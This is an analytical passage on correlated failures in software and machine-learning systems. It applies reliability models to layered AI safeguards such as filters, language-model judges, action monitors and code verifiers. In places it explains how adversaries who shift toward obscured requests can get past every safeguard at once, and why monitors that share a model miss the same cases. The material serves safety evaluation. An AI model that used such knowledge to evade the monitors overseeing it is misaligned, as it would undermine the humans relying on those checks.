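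| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three fail | Value under independence | Coincident-failure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FER+ (faces) | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 6.6% | 1.6% | 4 |
| DIGIT (speech) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 12.9% | 2.7% | 5 |
| SHOP (text) | 7.8%, 9.5%, 12.2% | 3.9% | 0.09% | 43 |
| FLUENT (speech) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 1.0% | 0.004% | 260 |

The ratio rises steeply as the systems become more accurate, as it did for van der Meulen's programs. The share of the best system's failures on which both others also fail varies much less, from 42% to 59% in these four datasets.

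When a system improved, it mostly fixed failures that at least one competitor already avoided. On average, both other systems also failed on 27% of the cases a system could have corrected, but on only 10% of those it did correct. Amazon's sentiment system corrected 303 errors when it improved on one dataset, and at least one competitor had already judged each of those texts correctly.

Toups and colleagues chose not to adjust for hard inputs. They argue that hardness depends on the observer, and they had no difficulty labelling the faces that all three systems misread. Their argument is consistent with the models, because a face that is easy for people can still have θ(x) close to 1 for every commercial recipe.

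### Shared errors among language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. The average was 42% on the first leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong options would give 13%, and 60% on the second, where it would give 33%.

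Pairs of models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more often, as did pairs of more accurate models. On the second leaderboard, the regression by Kim and colleagues predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different developers, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate.

This measure covers only questions on which both models failed, so it is not a joint failure rate. Two models could give the same answer on every shared failure and still rarely fail together.

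Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure closer to the covariance, called CAPA. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracies:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. CAPA normally uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option. If there are only two options and each model simply picks one, the numerator is twice the covariance of the models' scores, because a positive covariance adds equally to the probability that both are right and the probability that both are wrong. For two models with the same error rate p, it follows that

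probability that the second fails, given that the first has failed = p + κ(1 − p),

coincident-failure ratio = 1 + κ(1 − p) / p.

The same value of κ can therefore correspond to very different ratios. The table uses κ = 0.2.

| Error rate of each model | Chance of second failure after the first | Coincident-failure ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 28% | 2.8 |
| 1% | 21% | 21 |

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. On two sets of questions, the more accurate groups had higher κ. If κ rises while p falls, the coincident-failure ratio must rise faster than in the table.

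The chance level in CAPA assumes constant difficulty, meaning that a model is equally likely to be right on every question. The Eckhardt–Lee model therefore predicts a positive κ for any models for which the same questions are hard, even if their developers share nothing. Goel and colleagues tested whether difficulty explained the upward trend by grouping questions according to how many models answered them correctly. Similarity was about the same in every group, with a slight rise for the hardest questions, so they concluded that difficulty was not a major cause of the trend. But the variance of θ comes from differences between easy and hard questions, and this grouping removes most of those differences, so the test does not measure how much varying difficulty contributes to shared errors overall.

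They also compared Falcon Mamba, which has an unusual architecture, with transformers of similar accuracy. Without instruction training, κ was 0.06 between Falcon Mamba and a transformer from the same developer, but only 0.01 to 0.02 with transformers from two other developers. With instruction training, the values were 0.11 and about 0.06. Changing both the architecture and the developer reduced similarity, but not below zero. Two instruction-trained transformers from different developers had a κ of 0.16 to 0.17, which suggests that this training matters more than the architecture.

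Pairwise similarity between models is not enough to predict how often a large group fails together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics questions, or 5.2%, so no method of choosing among their answers could have been right on those questions. A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted only 2.3%, which is below the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, 3.0%. On a harder set, all the models failed on 13 of 298 questions. The probability that n models all fail is the average of θ(x)ⁿ, which for large n depends almost entirely on the questions with a difficulty near 1, whereas pairwise failure rates give only the average of θ(x)².

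### How well the assumptions fit

Whether two models trained on the same data are independent draws depends on whether the dataset counts as part of the recipe. If the dataset is fixed, it resembles a settled specification, and models trained with different seeds are independent draws. Retraining then shows how pairs that share this dataset behave. If each developer would otherwise have collected its own data, the shared dataset is a common influence that adds a further covariance to the probability of joint failure. Experimenters would have to retrain on several datasets to measure that covariance, because the influence does not vary within a single dataset.

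The models on a leaderboard are even further from independent draws. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that different vendors train on overlapping public texts, adapt the same base models and evaluate against the same tests. It advises measuring independence and repeating the measurement after every update. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. The share of leaderboard models that fail on a question is therefore a poor estimate of θ(x) if many of them descend from the same base model. That share still describes the available models, which may be what a buyer needs to know.

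Wrong labels are a more serious problem, because a mislabeled input looks just like a difficult one. Every model that classifies it correctly appears to fail. Suppose two models fail independently on 1% of inputs and 1% of the labels are wrong. Each model then appears to fail on about 2% of inputs, and both appear to fail on about 1%. The measured coincident-failure ratio is about 25, although the true ratio is 1.

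Wrong labels can also make accurate models seem more alike. Suppose each question has four options, models fail independently and choose among the wrong options at random, and 2% of the answers in the key are wrong. Two models with a true error rate of 40% would give the same answer on 35% of the questions that both seem to get wrong. For two models with an error rate of 5%, the figure would be 87%, because most of their shared apparent failures would be correct answers that the key marks as wrong. This could explain part of the rise in similarity with accuracy, but probably not all of it, since at an error rate of 30% the figure is only 38%, well below the 60% that Kim and colleagues found on average. The 17 questions that all 67 models failed are the most likely to have a wrong key, so checking their answers by hand would be an easy way to test this explanation.

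Test data can also differ from the demands in use. Benchmark designers usually leave out questions that every model can answer, but use may consist mostly of such routine demands. The coincident-failure ratio would then be much higher in use than on the benchmark. The chance that a second model fails when the first has failed is a better figure to carry over from the benchmark to use, because routine demands, on which no model fails, do not change it.

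An assessor can correct for different frequencies, as in Littlewood's hardware example, but not for kinds of input missing from the test set. From ResNet50's error rate on ordinary photographs, an assessor could not have predicted how often it fails on photographs with lines, or that the same lines would also make other architectures fail more often.

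## The models applied to layered AI safeguards

Developers rarely rely on a language model alone to refuse harmful requests. They add safeguards, such as a filter on incoming requests, a second model that checks the answers, or a monitor on the system's actions. Harm follows only if every safeguard misses the request, so n safeguards form a 1-out-of-n system. Unlike the versions in a protection system, safeguards have to catch something that is already wrong. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) adapted both models to this kind of task.

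### Faults in place of demands

Suppose engineers look for faults in one program with technique A, such as reading the code, and technique B, such as testing it. A fault survives only if both techniques miss it. The adapted model replaces demands with faults, and the demand profile with the probability that a randomly chosen fault is fault i. The difficulty θA(i) is the probability that a random application of technique A misses fault i, and θB(i) is the same probability for technique B. If the techniques work independently on any given fault, the Littlewood–Miller formula still applies, and the probability that both miss a randomly chosen fault is E[θAθB].

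If technique A is applied twice, the probability that both rounds miss a fault is E[θA²], as in the Eckhardt–Lee model. The second round finds fewer faults than it would if the rounds were independent, because the faults left after the first round tend to be those that A is less likely to detect.

To predict the effect on reliability, Littlewood and colleagues weight each fault by the share of the program's failures it causes. A technique that finds many faults may do little for reliability if those faults seldom cause failures.

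An experiment on railway signalling software illustrates the model. Researchers planted eight faults in each of two simulated programs, then had 27 students check the code and 36 others test it. The share of each group that missed a fault directly estimates its difficulty for that group. Some faults were hard for one group to find but much easier for the other. For example, 15% of the checkers and 94% of the testers missed one fault, while 81% of the checkers and 28% of the testers missed another.

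| Pair | Faults that both miss | Value under independence |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkers | 24.4% | 18.1% |
| Two testers | 30.6% | 23.3% |
| One checker and one tester | 18.9% | 20.6% |

The covariance for the mixed pair is negative, which was rare in the earlier evidence on pairs of programs. One reason may be that the profile contains only faults. It has no counterpart to the routine demands that raise the correlation between two versions, unless many of the faults are easy for both techniques. But sixteen faults are a small sample, and the covariance was slightly positive in one of the two programs.

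The result also depends on the mix of faults. A quarter of them concerned the routes that trains take over sections of track. Checkers missed 70% of these route faults and 33% of the others, while testers missed 29% and 55%. Using the average for each class of fault, Littlewood and colleagues calculated that in a program where route faults made up half the total, two testers would miss 19.2% of faults and a mixed pair 19.4%, so testing twice would be slightly better.

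That comparison is biased towards repetition because the averages leave out how much difficulty varies within a class. Littlewood and colleagues warn that such estimates are optimistic for a repeated technique. If we reweight the sixteen individual faults, two testers miss about 23% and the mixed pair about 19%. Two testers do better only when route faults make up more than about 63% of the total.

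### Two filters and a change in the requests

For AI safeguards, the demand x is a harmful request, and θA(x) is the probability that safeguard A misses it. False alarms on harmless requests combine in the opposite way to misses, because a single safeguard is enough to block a request.

Suppose two filters each miss 1% of plainly worded harmful requests and 50% of obscured ones, and that their misses are independent within each class. If 10% of harmful requests are obscured, each filter misses

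0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059, or 5.9%.

Multiplying the two rates gives 0.35%, but the true probability that both miss is

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025, or 2.5%.

This is about seven times higher, and almost all of it comes from the obscured requests. The next table changes only the share of obscured requests.

| Share of requests obscured | One filter misses | Value for both under independence | Both miss | Coincident-failure ratio |
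|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 0.02% | 0.26% | 12 |
| 10% | 5.9% | 0.35% | 2.5% | 7 |
| 50% | 25.5% | 6.5% | 12.5% | 1.9 |
| 100% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 1 |

In the last row the filters fail independently, yet the pair misses ten times as many requests as it did when 10% were obscured.

The models treat the demand profile as fixed, which is reasonable for a reactor because coolant leaks are not chosen to exploit weaknesses in the software. People who want a harmful answer, however, can switch to the kind of request that gets through. This changes Q(x), the probability of each request, but not θA(x) or θB(x). The joint miss rate can then rise to the largest value of θA(x) × θB(x) among the requests they are able to make, which is 25% here. If it did, a developer who had correctly measured 2.5% on ordinary traffic, without assuming independence, would underestimate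 the miss rate by a factor of ten.

The choice of requests also affects which safeguards make a good pair. A third filter that misses 10% of requests of either kind would be worse on ordinary traffic than the original filters, which each miss 5.9%. But if it were paired with one of them, the pair would miss 0.59% of ordinary traffic, and 5% if every request were obscured. The two original filters together miss 2.5% and 25%, respectively.

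### Fixed rules and language-model judges

A real pair of safeguards can behave similarly. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested five safeguards for AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to act, for example by running commands. The test set contained 560 actions that a safeguard should block. One safeguard was a set of 174 rules that look for fixed patterns in an action's text, and the other four were language models that judged each action.

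| Pair | Separate miss rates | Both miss | Value under independence | Coincident-failure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5%, 10.5% | 5.2% | 1.1% | 4.7 |
| The rules and one judge | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 0.9 |

When one of these judges missed an action, the other missed it 49% of the time, while the rules missed only 12% of the actions that a judge missed. Pairing a judge with the rules therefore caught more actions than pairing it with the other judge, even though the rules were less accurate than either judge. Misses overlapped about as much between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company, which is consistent with other researchers' findings that language models share errors.

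Making one safeguard more accurate did not always improve the combined system. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate by at least a fifth, but the new rules caught only actions that at least one of three judges already blocked.

Yang does not claim that rules and judges fail independently. The pair in the table had seven joint misses, and for another rule–judge pair the data were compatible with an odds ratio from 0.3 to 10, where 1 means independence. Multiplying miss rates also badly underestimates joint misses for the whole set of safeguards. The five separate rates multiply to about 4 joint misses per million actions, whereas all five safeguards missed 2 of the 560. Two cases give only a rough estimate, but the observed rate is about a thousand times the predicted one.

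The rules were also much weaker on unfamiliar material. They missed about 6% of the actions in two of the test set's three collections, and 53% in the third, which covered cloud services and other areas the rules were not written for. On another research team's set of risky commands, every safeguard missed most cases, and the rule–judge pairs were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. A change in the demand profile was enough to change both the miss rates and the dependence, even though nobody had chosen these actions to get past the safeguards.

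The definition of a miss can also change the result. One judge often referred actions to a human instead of blocking them, so its miss rate was 1.4% if referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses. Adding the rules reduced the number of actions that all four judges missed from 19 to 2 if referrals count as misses, and from 5 to 2 if they count as catches. The appropriate definition depends on whether a person is available to handle the referrals, and the study had no data on that.

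### What joint failure means when people choose the requests

Yang used fixed collections of actions and warns that the results put no limit on what someone could achieve by aiming at the actions that every safeguard misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, studied adversaries who adapt to the safeguards, using seven safeguards around two small open models from 2023. They distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse:

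- how often an adversary can achieve the same harmful goal against each of two safeguards, using a different request for each;
- how often two safeguards miss the same request;
- how often an adversary who faces all the safeguards together gets past them.

The Littlewood–Miller formula gives only the probability that two safeguards miss the same request. Two safeguards could each miss some request for the same goal, yet each catch every request that the other misses. If each were tested against its own adversary, they would look highly dependent, even though no single request got past both.

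The formula also assumes that both safeguards receive the same demand. In a real system the safeguards run in sequence, and some change the request or add instructions before the next one receives it. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that estimates based on testing safeguards one at a time were too low in every comparison precise enough to show a difference. The estimate for false alarms was also too low, at 60% of harmless test requests, while the full set refused 83%.

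A safeguard's measured strength depended on who chose the requests. One filter blocked every request from one source and none from another. The strongest safeguard let through 3% of one adversary's attempts and 19% of another's. Miss rates measured against one adversary, and any joint miss rates calculated from them, are therefore poor predictors of the rates against another.

The experiment also gives some support to the idea that shared difficulty makes safeguards fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed recorded which of 100 harmful goals an adversary achieved against each safeguard. The correlation between pairs of safeguards, excluding the strongest, averaged 0.585. Two runs against a model with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.62, so some goals were easier to achieve than others, regardless of the safeguard.

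To see how much of the correlation difficulty explained, they fitted a statistical model that assumes conditional independence, as Eckhardt and Lee did, but with goals in place of demands. Difficulty alone predicted a correlation of 0.487, or 83% of the observed average, and a second method gave 71%. For the other language model, which refused harmful requests more reliably, the share was about half as large. These figures are for goals, so they do not measure how often two safeguards miss the same request.

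Yang made a similar calculation for pairs of judges reviewing identical actions. Difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on which other safeguards were used to measure difficulty and how referrals were counted. Because this range is so wide, neither study shows how much of the dependence would remain if every demand were equally hard.

### A model that writes code and a model that checks it

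A verifier that checks a language model's code is also a safeguard, but the flaws it has to catch depend on the model that wrote the code. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* applies the Littlewood–Miller formula to this case. Let b(x) be the probability that the builder introduces a certain class of flaw on task x, and let t(x) be the probability that the verifier misses such a flaw if present. If these two failures are independent for any given task, the probability that a flaw escapes is E[b × t].

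The paper argues that a builder and a verifier derived from the same model, or trained on the same data, are likely to have a positive covariance, because the verifier will tend to overlook the patterns the builder tends to produce. It proposes measuring this with a coincident-failure ratio, the observed escape rate divided by the product of the builder's flaw rate and the verifier's miss rate. The verifier's miss rate is measured on flaws planted without using the builder. The ratio therefore equals the verifier's miss rate on the builder's flaws divided by its miss rate on planted ones.

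Suppose that one task in five is hard, with these probabilities:

| Tasks | Share | Builder introduces a flaw | Verifier misses a flaw | Flaw escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Easy | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Average | | 0.048 | 0.14 | 0.0204 |

If the builder and verifier failed independently, the escape rate would be 0.048 × 0.14 = 0.0067. The actual rate is about 3 times that because most of the builder's flaws are in hard tasks. The verifier misses 42.5% of the builder's flaws, compared with only 14% of flaws planted evenly across all tasks.

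In the example, if the tester puts half the planted flaws in hard tasks, the verifier misses 27.5% of them and the ratio falls to about 1.5, although neither the builder nor the verifier has changed. Planted flaws therefore have to follow the demand profile. The ratio of 3 arises without any shared model or training data, because some tasks are hard for both the builder and the verifier. A ratio above 1 therefore does not by itself show that a common origin causes the dependence. To show that, researchers would have to compare related builder–verifier pairs with unrelated ones on the same tasks, as the paper's proposed experiment would do.

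*Builder, Defender, Breaker* reports no new measurements, and it presents the claim about builders and verifiers with a common origin as a hypothesis. Its criticism of existing practice does not depend on whether the hypothesis is true. IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software, defines independence as technical, managerial and financial separation from the developer. Two organisations could meet all three conditions and still use the same language model, so meeting them is weak evidence that the organisations' mistakes won't coincide.

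According to the paper, tools that do not learn from data, such as code analysers and mathematical proofs, should provide independence for the flaws they cover. They cannot detect a mistake in the specification, and they miss any flaw outside their coverage, as Yang's rules did with cloud services. A human reviewer may also be independent of the builder, but perhaps less so after seeing the machine's verdict. The paper suggests testing this by comparing reviewers who see the verdict first with reviewers who record their own judgement first.

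### Dependence in safety documents

Developers and official bodies often justify using several safeguards by appealing to *defence in depth*, the principle that safety should survive the failure of some protections. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), the International AI Safety Report 2025 invokes this principle when it discusses misuse, and OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles. The principle does not require the protections to be independent, and the paper examines which AI safety techniques share failure modes.

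Alotaibi and Ahmed cite a 2025 work by Verma and colleagues that recommends combining defences because their mistakes are likely to be uncorrelated. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) is more careful. It multiplies the layers' miss rates to get the probability that an attack gets past every layer, but states that this assumes the layers fail independently and that the result needs correcting where they do not.

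Developers' own criteria may concern one safeguard at a time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's examples of possible tests. Staff playing the adversary would train or imitate a harmful agent and check that monitors detect its behaviour "with a high recall rate", meaning that they miss little of it. This is better than testing on ordinary traffic, because an adversary chooses the behaviour. The quoted tests neither assume that safeguards fail independently nor measure how often they fail together.

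A developer who knows only the separate miss rates of the two filters in the earlier example can conclude only that the pair misses between 0 and 50% of obscured requests. To narrow that range, the developer has to run both filters on the same obscured requests and count how many get past both.

The count needs repeating when people find new kinds of request or when a safeguard changes, and a change can be hard to notice. In Yang's study, a model other than the one requested answered 50 of the 112 batches sent to one judge. For 36 of those, the only sign was the replying model's name in the log.
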